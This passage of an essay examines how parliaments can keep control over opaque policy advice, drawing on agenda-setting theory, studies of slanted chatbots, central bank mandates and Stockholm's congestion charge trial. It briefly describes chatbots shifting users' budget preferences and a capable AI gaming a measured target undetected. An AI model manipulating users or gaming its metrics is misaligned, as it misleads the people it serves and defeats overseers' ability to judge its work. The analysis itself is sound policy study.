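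Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points (95% interval 2.4 to 9.0) and gave veterans 5.5 points more (3.0 to 8.0). Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot gave education 5.0 points more (2.6 to 7.4) and cut public safety by 6.6 (3.9 to 9.3). These four shifts also differed clearly from those of people who used the neutral chatbot. The shifts in the other categories were smaller and less certain.

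Among people who had a biased chatbot, 54% noticed the bias, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who did not. This suggests that a warning label may not be enough, but the evidence is tentative. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest protective effect, and people who noticed the bias may have differed from the rest in other ways. The biased chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but focused on different topics, such as security for the conservative chatbot and equity for the liberal one.

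*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such framing can shift opinion by itself. In the study, 336 people rated their support for US defence spending on an eight-point scale before and after talking to one of three chatbots. All three chatbots used the same accurate facts. One argued for cuts and another for increases, both in the language of careful spending, and the third stayed neutral. Support rose by 0.18 points with the chatbot that favoured increases, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one and by 0.44 with the one that favoured cuts.

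Only the chatbot that argued for increases differed clearly from the neutral one, although the paper's abstract suggests that both did. The researchers also instructed the two slanted chatbots to convince the user, so the experiment does not separate framing from ordinary advocacy.

Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people moved away from a chatbot whose values clashed with theirs, but the evidence for it is thin. Of the 35 conservatives who heard the case for cuts, 12 ended up wanting more spending, but so did 9 of the 35 conservatives who used the neutral chatbot. Most of the liberals who "resisted" the case for increases had not changed their answer. Voters' values cannot be counted on to protect them from a slanted adviser.

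### Rival menus

The obvious remedy for a monopoly over the ballot is competition. If *m* is 100 and *q* is 40, a ministry with sole control of the ballot can get 160. If the opposition can put its own plan beside the ministry's, it can win the median voter with 130. The ministry can reply with 115, and if both sides mainly want to win, their proposals end up near 100. Romer and Rosenthal were less sure about real politics, where drafting a serious alternative takes money and expertise. They left open whether competition would bring the result all the way to the median or leave the setter with some power.

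AI makes a serious alternative much easier to draft, but it has to come from a rival who wants something different, because extra options from the same source are worth much less. In *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014) used Oregon votes from 1980 to 1983 to study what school boards do when they may offer two budgets at once. The theory predicts that a board with this choice will offer only one, since a cheaper alternative can only take votes away from the budget the board prefers. A ministry that does offer three plans has probably made sure that it would accept any of them.

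Even systems from different companies may produce similar options. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. Each model did this six times per country, for a total of 48 budgets. On average, the models gave pensions 15.3% in Spain and 14.1% in Germany, whereas European countries spend 40% to 45% of their social budgets on them. The models gave housing about 8.7% in Spain, roughly four times its real share. The researchers think the models reflect what people talk about more than what governments pay for.

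The gap is partly a product of the design. The real figures cover only five of the twelve areas, and the others, which include education, the environment and justice, took about two fifths of the models' money. Within those five, the models still gave pensions only about a quarter of the money, compared with roughly half in reality. Departing from present budgets is not always a mistake, since a country might do well to spend more on housing. But most pension spending goes towards promises that governments have already made, and the models were not told to respect them.

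The two most similar models were Claude, from the United States, and DeepSeek, from China, with a correlation of 0.99 between their average budgets for Spain. A parliament could easily have picked this pair for their independence. A correlation that high can still hide large disagreements. Claude gave pensions 25.6% of Spain's budget and DeepSeek gave them 16.4%, a difference of about $36 billion on a budget of $390 billion. Voters would have had a real choice between the two plans, but none of the four models offered a plan that resembled what Spain does now. A rival menu should therefore include the present policy, with only the changes needed to keep it going.

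Stronger models have since replaced all four, and nobody can assume that they divide budgets in the same way.

### Amendments and rejected options

A right to amend would end the board's power in the setter model. A member could move to replace 160 with 100, the median voter would agree, and the threat of 40 would no longer matter. Garrett and McCubbins stress that voters in local referendums have no such right. The members voting on the pension bill don't have it either.

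Members could instead amend the AI system's instructions, for example by adding a rule that nobody in heavy manual work retires later than 66, and have it run the comparison again. They would still depend on the system for the claim that no cheaper package exists.

Free amendment can also lead to endless debate. When majority preferences form a cycle, as in the second pension example, some amendment can always defeat the latest version. Romer and Rosenthal credit controlled agendas, by contrast, with always producing a decision. A parliament can limit the number of rounds, but then whoever decides the order of the votes gains some of the setter's power. Garrett and McCubbins describe a related problem in Austin, Texas, where officials asked voters to approve many separate borrowing measures in the 1980s and 1990s. Voters who see options one at a time can't compare them, and may use up the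 money on an early project before a better one reaches the ballot.

Publishing the rejected options takes almost no effort and would have exposed the missing inheritance tax. But a system can generate thousands of packages, too many for citizens to read. It would be more useful to require, for each group that loses under the bill, a short description of the best rejected plan that would have spared it. Roofers would see how much it would cost to leave the retirement age at 66, and who would bear that cost. Inheritance tax would probably appear in at least one of those descriptions if the system had considered it.

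The publication should also include repeated runs. When DeepSeek divided the Spanish budget six times under identical instructions, the share for health ranged from 7% to 24%. An official could run such a system until it produced a plan they liked, publish only that plan, and truthfully say that the AI had recommended it.

None of these measures addresses the influence that Fisher and colleagues found, because their participants could already amend anything. To counter it, members would need to hear from advisers with opposing slants or write down their own priorities before consulting any system. Writing down priorities is weak protection by itself, because the participants had drawn up their own budgets before the chatbot changed their minds.

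### Who controls the fallback

A better fallback is the remedy with the best evidence behind it, because Oregon tried one on real voters. The fallback has to be bearable as well as outside the setter's control. Oregon's boards had no control over the 1916 formula, yet it worked strongly in their favor. For the pension fund, parliament could decide years in advance that if a reform fails, contributions rise automatically by just enough to keep pensions going for another two years. Members could then refuse a plan they distrusted, and the ministry would have time to write another.

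If members of parliament are too comfortable with the automatic rise, they may never pass a reform. Josephine County's pupils went without music teachers partly because the adults could put off a decision. A two-year limit solves this problem only if members believe it will be enforced.

A setter can also let the fallback get worse. Romer and Rosenthal use the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one, so a department that is also responsible for repairs has a reason to neglect them. Holding back the pension bill until the money has nearly run out would have the same effect. Parliament can prevent this by fixing the date of the vote well in advance.

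Finally, an adviser with no power over the fallback may still be the one who describes it. Suppose that the true *q* is 90, but members believe a forecast that puts it at 40. They will accept 160 when they should have accepted no more than 110. Oregon's voters made this kind of error when they overlooked the state's aid. If the same AI system writes the pension bill and the forecast of what happens without it, members have no protection against a forecast that is too bleak. The state's own auditors can do this part of the analysis instead, because projecting the fund's income and payments over the next two years is mostly bookkeeping.

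## Central banks and approval of a mandate instead of each decision

Oregon's school boards drew much of their power from being able to repeat a vote until they won. In Britain, Parliament has given a nine-member committee at the Bank of England a mandate, and only the committee votes on interest rates.

Under this arrangement, voters only have to judge whether low inflation is a sensible goal and whether the Bank has achieved it, not whether the interest rate should be 4% or 3.75%. If AI analysis becomes too hard for people to follow, a mandate might let parliaments keep control of it without evaluating each recommendation.

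### How the Bank of England's mandate works

Until 1997 the chancellor of the exchequer, Britain's finance minister, set interest rates after taking the Bank of England's advice. Gordon Brown gave up this power five days after the May 1997 general election, and Parliament put the change into law the following year. The Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Treasury to define price stability at least once every twelve months, according to HM Treasury's *HMT monetary policy remit*. Since 2003 the Treasury has defined it as consumer price inflation of 2% a year. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee votes on the interest rate about eight times a year, and the Bank publishes how each member voted.

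If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must send the chancellor an open letter. Under HM Treasury's (2024) remit for the Bank, the letter must cover what the committee is doing in response, how soon it thinks inflation should return to 2%, and how it has traded off stable inflation against stable output.

No governor had to write such a letter for almost ten years, but they have since become common. Bailey (2025), the current governor, wrote one in September 2025 about inflation of 3.8% and another that December about inflation of 3.2% (Bailey, 2025). The Bank of England (2026) sent another in April 2026, when inflation was 3.3%. In reply, HM Treasury (2026) acknowledged a forecast that inflation would still be 3.3% in the third quarter because the Iran war had raised energy costs. Letters this frequent are no longer much of a warning, but they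 put a dated explanation and a forecast on the public record, which anyone can later compare with what happened.

The committee can reverse a rate decision at its next meeting, but it cannot undo the effects on people who lost a job or a house in the meantime. Parliament can amend or repeal the mandate by ordinary law. The 1998 Act also lets the Treasury give the Bank orders on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, subject to Parliament's approval, but no government has used this power.

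### Why politicians gave the decision away

The argument that persuaded many economists to support central bank independence would hold even if every minister knew as much about economics as central bankers do. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a well-meaning, well-informed government can do worse by choosing the best policy each year than by binding itself in advance. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

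Suppose unemployment is 6% whenever inflation turns out as people expected. Each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by one point, because wages are already fixed and labour becomes cheaper for firms. The government would like 2% unemployment and no inflation, and it adds the squares of the two misses to measure how badly it has done:

loss = (unemployment − 2)² + inflation²

If the government promises zero inflation and keeps its word, the loss is 4² + 0² = 16. But once firms and unions have signed wage agreements based on that promise, the government can do better by breaking it. Inflation of 2% would cut unemployment to 4%, for a loss of 2² + 2² = 8. Unions anticipate this and expect 2%, and then the government's best choice is 3%. If they expect 3%, its best choice is 3.5%. Inflation settles at 4%, where a further surprise would do as much harm as good. Since nobody is surprised by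 then, unemployment is back at 6%, and the loss is 32, twice what it would have been if the government had been unable to break its promise.

In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Under a banker who gives inflation four times the government's weight, inflation would settle at 1% and the public's loss would fall to 17. A banker who cared only about inflation would reduce the loss to 16, and would be the best choice if economies never suffered shocks. But they do. Suppose that after wages are fixed, unemployment randomly rises or falls by five points, with equal odds, and whoever is in charge can then respond.

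| Who decides | Average inflation | Unemployment after a bad shock | Unemployment after a good shock | Average loss to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | 4% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 44.5 |
| Banker who gives inflation four times the weight | 1% | 10% | 2% | 34 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation | 0% | 11% | 1% | 41 |

The moderately conservative banker does best on average, but she lets unemployment reach 10% in a bad year, when the elected government would have held it to 8.5%. The people who lose their jobs that year are harmed by a policy that gives everyone stable prices. The argument also depends on the government wanting unemployment below the rate the economy can sustain. A government content with that rate, 6%, would have no reason to break its promise, so it would not need the banker.

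Britain's arrangement differs somewhat from Rogoff's scheme, because ministers still choose the inflation target and the committee need not be more averse to inflation than they are. The committee only has to be free of the temptation to surprise people with higher inflation before an election.

Pension policy has a similar problem. A parliament can vote today to raise the retirement age in fifteen years, and a later government can cancel the rise just before an election. An AI adviser that ministers can overrule does not prevent this, however good its advice. To make the commitment hold, parliament would have to give the system, or an agency that uses it, a power that ministers cannot easily take back. That is a bigger step than taking its advice, and mistakes that nobody can detect would do more damage.

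### When delegation is acceptable

In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini use a formal model to compare an elected politician with an independent official. The politician wants to win the next election, so results need only be good enough for that. The official wants a reputation for competence and gains from any success that people attribute to ability. The paper concludes that the official is the better choice for technical tasks where ability matters more than effort, or where people are very unsure whether the policymaker has the ability.

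*Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, an earlier version by Alesina and Tabellini (2003), lists more conditions. Politicians tend to be preferable when the public may change its mind about what it wants, when a policy has to fit with others so that the losers can be compensated, and when large groups of voters are in conflict over who gets what. Officials tend to be preferable when policy is prone to time inconsistency or when small, powerful lobbies have a lot at stake. By the lobbying test, an independent official could reasonably have regulated California's car insurance in 1988, but Proposition 103 gave the job to an elected one.

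Politicians may not follow this advice even when it is right. Alesina and Tabellini find that politicians prefer to keep control of redistributive policies whether or not that serves the public.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets stricter conditions in his book *Unelected Power*, because he cares about legitimacy as well as performance. He argues that a legislature should delegate only if society has settled on a goal and can state it in advance, and the agency will not have to make large choices about who gains and who loses. Outsiders must also be able to measure the results, and the legislature must be able to change or withdraw the mandate.

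Central banks themselves no longer meet these conditions comfortably. In slides for a talk on his book *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) points out that since the financial crisis they have bought assets on a vast scale, steered the supply of credit and gained new regulatory powers. Tucker thinks the standard defence of their independence does not cover all of this.

The pension bill is less suited to approval by mandate. Parliament can easily state the goal, but the bill also decides who loses, and its results will take decades to appear.

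### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

British inflation rose above its 2% target after July 2021, peaked at 11.1% in October 2022 and was still 4.6% a year later, according to Gulliver-Needham's *Chancellor Hunt reaffirms commitment to BoE's 2% inflation target*. In November 2023 the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, reaffirmed both the target and the independence of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, and the Bank's governor kept his job.

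Everyone could see the failure, but its causes were less clear. Inflation in October 2022 was partly the result of soaring energy prices across Europe after Russia invaded Ukraine, and partly of the committee's decisions in 2021, since interest rates take a year or two to have their full effect. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* argues that the Bank seriously underestimated the energy shock and at first assumed the rise in inflation was temporary. The Bank had probably put too much faith in "anchored expectations", the idea that firms and households would go on expecting inflation to return to target.

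Somebody had to review the forecasts to separate bad luck from bad judgment. In July 2023 the Bank's governing board announced that Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, would do so. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) examined how the Bank made its forecasts and presented them to the public, and how the committee used them. The Bank of England's *Forecasting for Monetary Policy making and communication* (2024) lists twelve recommendations. A sceptic could have expected a gentle report, because the Bank had chosen its own examiner and he was a fellow central banker.

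Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, welcomed Bernanke's review and found its language diplomatic. They thought it had exposed some deep-seated failings and added several more. Their article appeared in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection edited by Aikman and Barwell (2024) with contributions from people who follow the Bank professionally. Robert Wood of the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics called Bernanke's review a huge missed opportunity. Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price warned that guiding markets with several interest rate scenarios might make Britain's borrowing more expensive.

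All this was a mild punishment for missing the target by nine points. It worked fairly well as a way of finding out what had gone wrong, because many people outside the Bank could follow its reasoning well enough to say where it was mistaken. The chancellor had decided to keep the mandate before the review came out, but a later government that wanted to change it would at least know the arguments.

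### A court asks for reasons

An inflation figure cannot show what else a central bank did to reach it. In March 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) began buying large quantities of government bonds to push inflation up towards its target. A group of Germans complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The Court of Justice of the European Union found the purchases lawful in December 2018, but the German judges disagreed by seven votes to one on 5 May 2020 (Freshfields, *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs*, 2020).

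The Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) explains that Germany's government and its parliament, the Bundestag, had violated the complainants' rights by failing to challenge the ECB over its reasoning. According to Noerr's *European Central Bank's public sector purchase programme (PSPP)* (2020), the judges thought the ECB had considered its monetary aim but not the economic side effects. Very low interest rates reduce what savers and pension schemes earn, raise house prices and keep weak companies in business. The judges wanted evidence that the ECB had weighed these effects against the benefits, but they did not rule that the purchases were bad policy.

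The Federal Constitutional Court (2020) therefore obliged the government and the Bundestag to press the ECB for a proportionality assessment, an account of whether the benefits justified the harm. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have had to stop taking part if the ECB did not produce a convincing assessment within three months, as Bündnis Bürgerwille's *Successful constitutional complaint against the public sector purchase program (PSPP)* describes from the complainants' side.

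The ECB discussed the question at its June meeting and allowed the Bundesbank to give Berlin documents, some of them confidential. In July the Bundestag declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. In 2021 the German court refused to order anything further. The dispute over who had the right to judge the ECB took longer to resolve. Within days of the judgment, the EU court restated that only it could find that an EU institution had broken EU law, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany in June 2021 and dropped them that December, after the German government formally committed itself to the primacy of EU law.

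The judges had identified a real gap, although it is easy to be cynical about a court that threatened to halt one of the largest financial programmes in the world and dropped the threat after receiving some documents. The ECB's goal was monetary, but its means involved choices between savers and borrowers that no elected body had made. Requiring the ECB to write those choices down gave the Bundestag something to debate, and judges could ask for this without being able to run an economic model.

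A court that made the same demand of an AI system would get a proportionality assessment within minutes, and it would probably be well written. The models that Lucau and Voicu tested on Romanian bills wrote plausible reasons, some with no basis in fact. Economists could compare the ECB's account with what had happened to house prices and savings, but if the pension system reported that it had weighed roofers' interests against the fund's, a judge could confirm only that it had given this explanation, not that the explanation described how it had reached its recommendation.

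The ECB's mandate is also much harder to withdraw than the Bank of England's. It is part of the EU treaties, so every member state would have to agree to change it, and Ireland might have to hold another referendum.

### The dispute over the Federal Reserve

In the United States, Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and high employment. The seven governors on its board serve terms of up to fourteen years, and the president can remove them only "for cause". Since returning to office in 2025, President Donald Trump has demanded lower interest rates, threatened to fire the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, and tried to remove another governor, Lisa Cook. His Justice Department also opened an investigation into Powell (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *It's been a weird 24 hours for the Fed* (2026) reports that a Republican senator, Thom Tillis, held up the nomination of Powell's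 successor to protest the investigation, which he considered a pretext.

Trump accuses Cook of fraud in mortgage applications from 2021, before she joined the board. She denies it. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that she could stay in office while she fights her dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority upheld the governors' legal protection and held that the president must give a governor notice and a hearing. It did not decide whether the allegations, if true, would be sufficient cause to dismiss her. On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Fed is currently the only exception to that rule for senior executive officials. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in Cook's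 case, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice, took over as chairman in May. The Fed still declined to cut rates in July (Hoffman, *Warsh's Fed holds, but Trump stands by his man*, 2026), and in September it raised them for the first time in more than three years (CBS News, *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation*, 2026). In October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" into Cook. No earlier president had tried to remove a governor in the Fed's 113 years (Rugaber, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). The committee's three members are Trump's chief economic adviser and two other officials he picked for their posts. On 17 November Cook's lawyers said she would not attend its December hearing because they believed the White House had already decided to fire her (ABC News, *Federal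 Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026).

The September rate rise is some evidence that the protections work, because the president's nominee led a decision that the president did not want. But it is only one decision, and a Fed that feared for its independence might also have raised rates to demonstrate that independence.

Congress could abolish the governors' protection, or order lower rates, by passing a law, but its members would have to vote for that in public and answer for the inflation that followed. A president who replaces governors one at a time could gain much the same control without a vote to change the mandate. This would be even easier with an AI system. If a minister disliked its pension advice, the ministry could reword its instructions or switch to another model without alleging misconduct or changing the mandate parliament had approved. Legislators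 who delegate to such a system would therefore need to control changes to its instructions as well as to its goal.

### Whether the arrangement is itself undemocratic

Trump's position has a democratic argument in it, whatever his motive. Americans can vote out a president but not a Fed governor. Tucker, who wants central banks to stay independent, makes the same complaint in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*: "we cannot vote out our unelected governors." Tucker adds that judges cannot solve the problem, because keeping officials within the law does not give voters a say in what they do. Raising interest rates is never a purely technical decision, since it takes money from people with mortgages and rewards people with savings.

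Defenders of independence reply that an elected parliament chose the arrangement and can end it. This is true of Britain, but investors would probably charge the government more to borrow as soon as it announced that ministers would set interest rates again. Parliament's power to withdraw the mandate is therefore more suited to emergencies than to routine use.

A better reply is that voters never decided interest rates. Before 1997 a single minister set them after talking to the governor, with the next election in mind. The public may well find it easier to judge a committee that publishes its votes and has to explain why it missed its target. Higher rates hurt people with mortgages and help savers, but governments can compensate the losers through taxes and benefits, and the effects reverse when rates fall again.

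These replies work well for ordinary changes in interest rates but less well for bond purchases, which can expose taxpayers to large losses and raise the price of assets that mostly richer people own. Britain deals with this partly by involving the chancellor. HM Treasury's *Letter from the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the Governor* (2026) records that in 2022 the chancellor and the governor agreed to lower the ceiling on the Bank's holdings every six months as it ran them down. An elected minister is therefore accountable for the ceiling, while the committee is accountable for its decisions within it.

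### What carries over to AI advice

Hendry and Muellbauer could add to Bernanke's list of failings because they know how such forecasting models work. If the Bank had relied on analysis as opaque as the pension bill's, nobody could have written that list.

Parliament could still delegate interest rates to an opaque system and judge it by results. Britain's statistics office publishes inflation every month, independently of the Bank, and Parliament could take the power back after several bad years. But it would know less than it did in 2024. If inflation reached 11%, the system's own account might be the only detailed explanation of whether the system or the energy market was to blame. Parliament could do little more to check that account than compare Britain with countries where human central bankers had faced the same energy prices.

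Few policy fields have a measure as good as inflation.

| Field | Possible measure | When results appear | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | Minutes without power per household | Within a year | A network can look reliable while its owner neglects investment |
| Hospital waiting lists | Weeks from referral to treatment | Every month | Managers can change who counts as waiting |
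| Road safety | Deaths and serious injuries | Within a few years | Traffic and weather also affect the numbers |
| Financial stability | Banking crises | Perhaps after decades | Quiet years prove little |
| Pensions | Incomes in old age, solvency of the fund | After decades | The main dispute is over who pays |
| Defence | Attacks deterred | Possibly never | Nobody can count attacks that did not happen |

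Tucker wants financial stability policy to be more insulated from politics, according to the economics blog Money and Banking, but regulators in this field are hard to judge by results. Suppose a good regulator allows a 5% chance of a crisis each year and a bad one allows 10%. The good regulator has about a 60% chance of avoiding a crisis for ten years, and the bad one has about a 35% chance. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would, after ten years without a crisis, be only 63% confident that the country had the good one. Ten years of monthly inflation figures provide much more evidence about how well a central bank is doing its job.

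Even a measure taken frequently is safe only if the agency cannot manipulate it. If a hospital manager shortens a waiting list by crossing people off it, a patient or journalist will eventually expose this. A more capable AI system might find ways to improve the figure that nobody recognises as cheating. A mandate may not be able to constrain an agent far more capable than its overseers, and this problem is harder than any that central banking has posed.

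An agency could publish a monthly solvency figure for the pension fund, but it would be a forecast, because nobody can observe what the fund will owe in 2060 the way price collectors can observe what bread costs today. A trial of the reform before the final vote would provide some real evidence, but not about what the fund will owe in 2060.

Parliament could delegate a narrower task. It could tell an agency to keep the fund's reserves at two years' worth of payments, and let it move contributions by up to one percentage point to do so. Auditors can count reserves, the adjustment takes effect within months, and the limit caps what anyone can lose. The agency could use any AI system it liked, because its mistakes would show up in the accounts. Parliament would still set the retirement age itself, since roofers and professors have different interests in that decision. Such an agency could not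 carry out the nine-part reform, which includes the retirement age. If the fund needs all nine parts to survive, members would still have to vote on a bill they cannot check.

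## Stockholm's congestion charge and voting after a trial

A parliament that cannot check a forecast of a policy's effects can try the policy before voting on it. Stockholm did this in 2006 with a charge for driving into or out of the inner city. Shortly before the charge began, about a third of people with an opinion supported it. After a seven-month trial, a majority of the city's voters chose to make it permanent.

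### A charge that broke a promise

Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised no road tolls in the coming term. The party then needed the Greens to support its national government, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charging in Stockholm. The head of the city's charging office later said that local Social Democrats had seen the trial as "the most expensive way ever devised to commit political suicide" (quoted in Eliasson 2014, *The Stockholm congestion charges*).

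Opponents called for a referendum because they expected to win it. The Social Democrats quietly welcomed the idea, since people could then vote against the charge and still vote for the party. But the politicians scheduled the vote for September 2006, after the trial. Judging by polls from 2005, an earlier vote would have gone against the charge by about two to one.

The charge ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006, and extra public transport ran from August 2005 to the end of 2006, according to Eliasson et al.'s (2008) summary of the official evaluation. Cameras at 18 points around the inner city recorded each car, and drivers paid one to two euros per crossing on weekdays, up to six euros a day.

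The city wanted to cut car traffic across this boundary by 10 to 15%. Soederholm's *Evaluation of the Stockholm taxation trial* put the fall up to the end of May at 20 to 25%, or 90,000 to 100,000 fewer crossings a day. Eliasson later put it at about 22%. On the main roads, the time drivers lost in queues fell by a third in the morning and by half in the afternoon.

Switching the charge on and off gave unusually good evidence of its effect on traffic. The extra buses had already been running for four months when the charge began, and traffic dropped on its first day. The buses kept running after the charge stopped in July, but traffic rose again to within 5 to 10% of its 2005 level. When the charge returned in August 2007, traffic fell to about 19% below the 2005 level. Because traffic changed with the charge each time, it is hard to attribute the reductions to the buses.

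In the September referendum, 53% of valid votes were for the charge. The centre-right parties, which had opposed it, won the city and national elections held the same day. They kept their promise to respect the referendum result. They also negotiated a transport package worth about ten billion euros, in which the income from the charge would pay for a new bypass.

### The suburbs' votes

Commuters from the suburbs paid the charge too, but only the city's referendum counted, because the charge applied entirely within the city's borders. About half of the neighbouring municipalities held referendums anyway, according to *The Stockholm congestion charging system*. If their votes had been added to the city's, the charge would have lost.

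Eliasson objects that this total is skewed, because the only suburbs that held a vote had centre-right majorities and polls there already showed opposition. He adds that people living inside the boundary paid more on average than those outside and saved less time. A vote of the whole county would have been a fairer test. In surveys, support was consistently about three points higher in the city than in the county, so a county-wide vote might well have been close to even. The result may therefore have depended on who could vote, and a trial cannot settle who should.

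### Why people changed their minds

Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote. The percentages leave out the undecided.

| Survey | State of the charge | Would vote Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Decided but not begun | 43% |
| 2005 | Shortly before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Four months after its return | 65% |
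| 2010 | Permanent | 67% |
| 2011 | Permanent | 68% |

Eliasson came to doubt that support for the charge rose because people saw it work. He, Hultkrantz and colleagues had taken that view in *The Stockholm congestion* (2009), calling the visible improvement in travel times pivotal. But surveys up to 2011 showed that people's beliefs about how well the charge worked had changed rather little, and by 2010 were back to roughly their 2004 level, while support stayed high. Support more than tripled from its low point even among those who said the charge had no effect on congestion. Among drivers who paid the charge often, support rose from 15% to 53%.

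Another explanation is that people prefer the status quo, so those who resist a new charge may later resist its removal. Hess and Börjesson (2019) compared two cities in Sweden, one in Finland and one in France, and concluded that acceptance of the status quo explained the rise in support better than changes in attitudes or self-interest. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, surveyed people in Gothenburg before and after the city introduced a charge and also found that preference for the status quo was the main reason support rose.

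But the charge had not been in force since the start of August when Stockholm voted. The streets were crowded again, and a majority chose to bring the charge back. If attachment explains that vote, people were attached to a policy they had got used to over seven months and no longer feared, not simply to the rule in force on the day.

Eliasson favours a third account, in which people came to see the charge as a different kind of measure. Before the trial the two sides argued about the evils of cars, the freedom to drive and the mayor's broken promise. Self-interest cannot explain why support fell most among people who would not have to pay. After the referendum the charge had a democratic mandate and helped to pay for a road, so it no longer looked like an attack on motorists. The share of favourable press articles also rose from 3% to 42% during the trial. In *The development of public attitudes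 towards the Stockholm congestion trial*, Winslott-Hiselius, Brundell-Freij and colleagues found that the press and the public changed their views at the same time, so it is hard to say which led.

These explanations have different consequences for self-government. If people learned from the trial, it gave them much of what they would have gained from understanding a forecast. If they merely got used to the charge, a government could win approval for many policies, including bad ones, by imposing them first. Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to override public opinion on the grounds that voters will be pleased afterwards, and leaves the question open.

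### Gothenburg kept a charge that voters rejected

Gothenburg introduced its charge in January 2013, and traffic across the boundary fell by about 12%, roughly half as much as in Stockholm. Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2017), in *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, report that support stood at 27% just before it began. A majority voted to abolish the charge in a September 2014 referendum, but 45% voted to keep it by their account, and 43% by others. A poll and a referendum are not strictly comparable, but support rose about as much as in Stockholm, even though the benefit was much smaller. That fits the idea that people come to accept what they are used to.

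The vote was advisory, and the city kept the charge. According to Transport & Environment, it did so because the council wanted to protect funding for a rail tunnel under the city centre. An official estimate put the tunnel's benefits at less than half its cost. In 2015 the city raised the charge to help pay for the package, although congestion did not justify the increase. By 2016 support was falling.

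Stockholm voted before negotiating the package that depended on the charge, whereas Gothenburg's council agreed its package in 2009, more than three years before the charge began and almost five years before the vote. Cancelling Gothenburg's charge would have taken one decision, but because the package was already agreed, it would also have left a tunnel short of funding. Börjesson and Kristoffersson add that the many parties to such a package cannot easily change it when new cost estimates arrive.

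### New York and the problem of seeing an effect

New York has charged drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street since 5 January 2025, without holding a referendum. *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing* (Trotter, 2026) recounts how Governor Hochul paused the plan, revived it at a lower price and later became its best-known defender.

Opinion in New York City seems to have followed Stockholm's pattern. In December 2024, 32% of the city's voters supported the toll and 56% opposed it. By March 2025, 42% wanted to keep it and 35% wanted to end it (Streetsblog NYC, 2025). But Siena College changed the wording of its question between the two polls, which may explain part of the shift. Statewide, Siena College (2025) found in June that 44% wanted to end the toll and 37% wanted to keep it. As in Stockholm, the result depends on who is polled, and the March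 poll left out drivers from New Jersey (NY1, 2025). Hochul won re-election in November 2026, and Colon (2026), in *Election Recap*, counts this as a victory for the toll, though people choose a governor for many reasons.

New York's traffic figures are harder to interpret than Stockholm's. *ICYMI* (2026), published by the MTA, which runs the toll, reports that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a drop of 11%, and that weekday speeds there were 4% higher than in 2024. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) finds that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 fell another 3.4% from the same period of 2025. Yet the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds has fallen to 6.5 miles an hour, its lowest on record. A study based on Google Maps data estimates that traffic in the zone moves about 11% faster than it would without the toll.

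All of these can be true at once, since taxis may be slower than before and still faster than they would have been without the toll. But a taxi passenger in New York can observe only the speed. To know how the toll affected it, she has to trust someone's estimate of how fast taxis would be without the toll. A trial lets voters judge a policy without such an estimate only if the effect is large compared with normal variation, as it was in Stockholm, or if the authorities switch the policy off again so that people can compare.

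### What a trial can replace

Stockholm's planners used a transport model to forecast a 16% fall in traffic during the charged hours. The actual fall was 20%. Drivers were much worse at judging their own behaviour. Even after the charge had begun, their survey answers implied a fall of 5 to 10%, whereas private car trips across the boundary fell by about 30%. After the trial, voters could look at traffic counts without having to trust the model or their own judgement. They could have done the same if an AI system had produced the forecast and no engineer could understand it.

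Parliament could test parts of the pension bill in a similar way, for example by raising contributions for two years and seeing whether employers cut jobs. But a two-year trial would be too short to show how working until 68 affects a roofer's health at 75.

Even a congestion charge has some effects that develop slowly. Between 2006 and 2009, Stockholm's drivers became about a fifth more responsive to the charge, probably because they had more time to find alternatives. In Gothenburg, drivers became less responsive over the years. A short trial would have understated the lasting effect in Stockholm and overstated it in Gothenburg.

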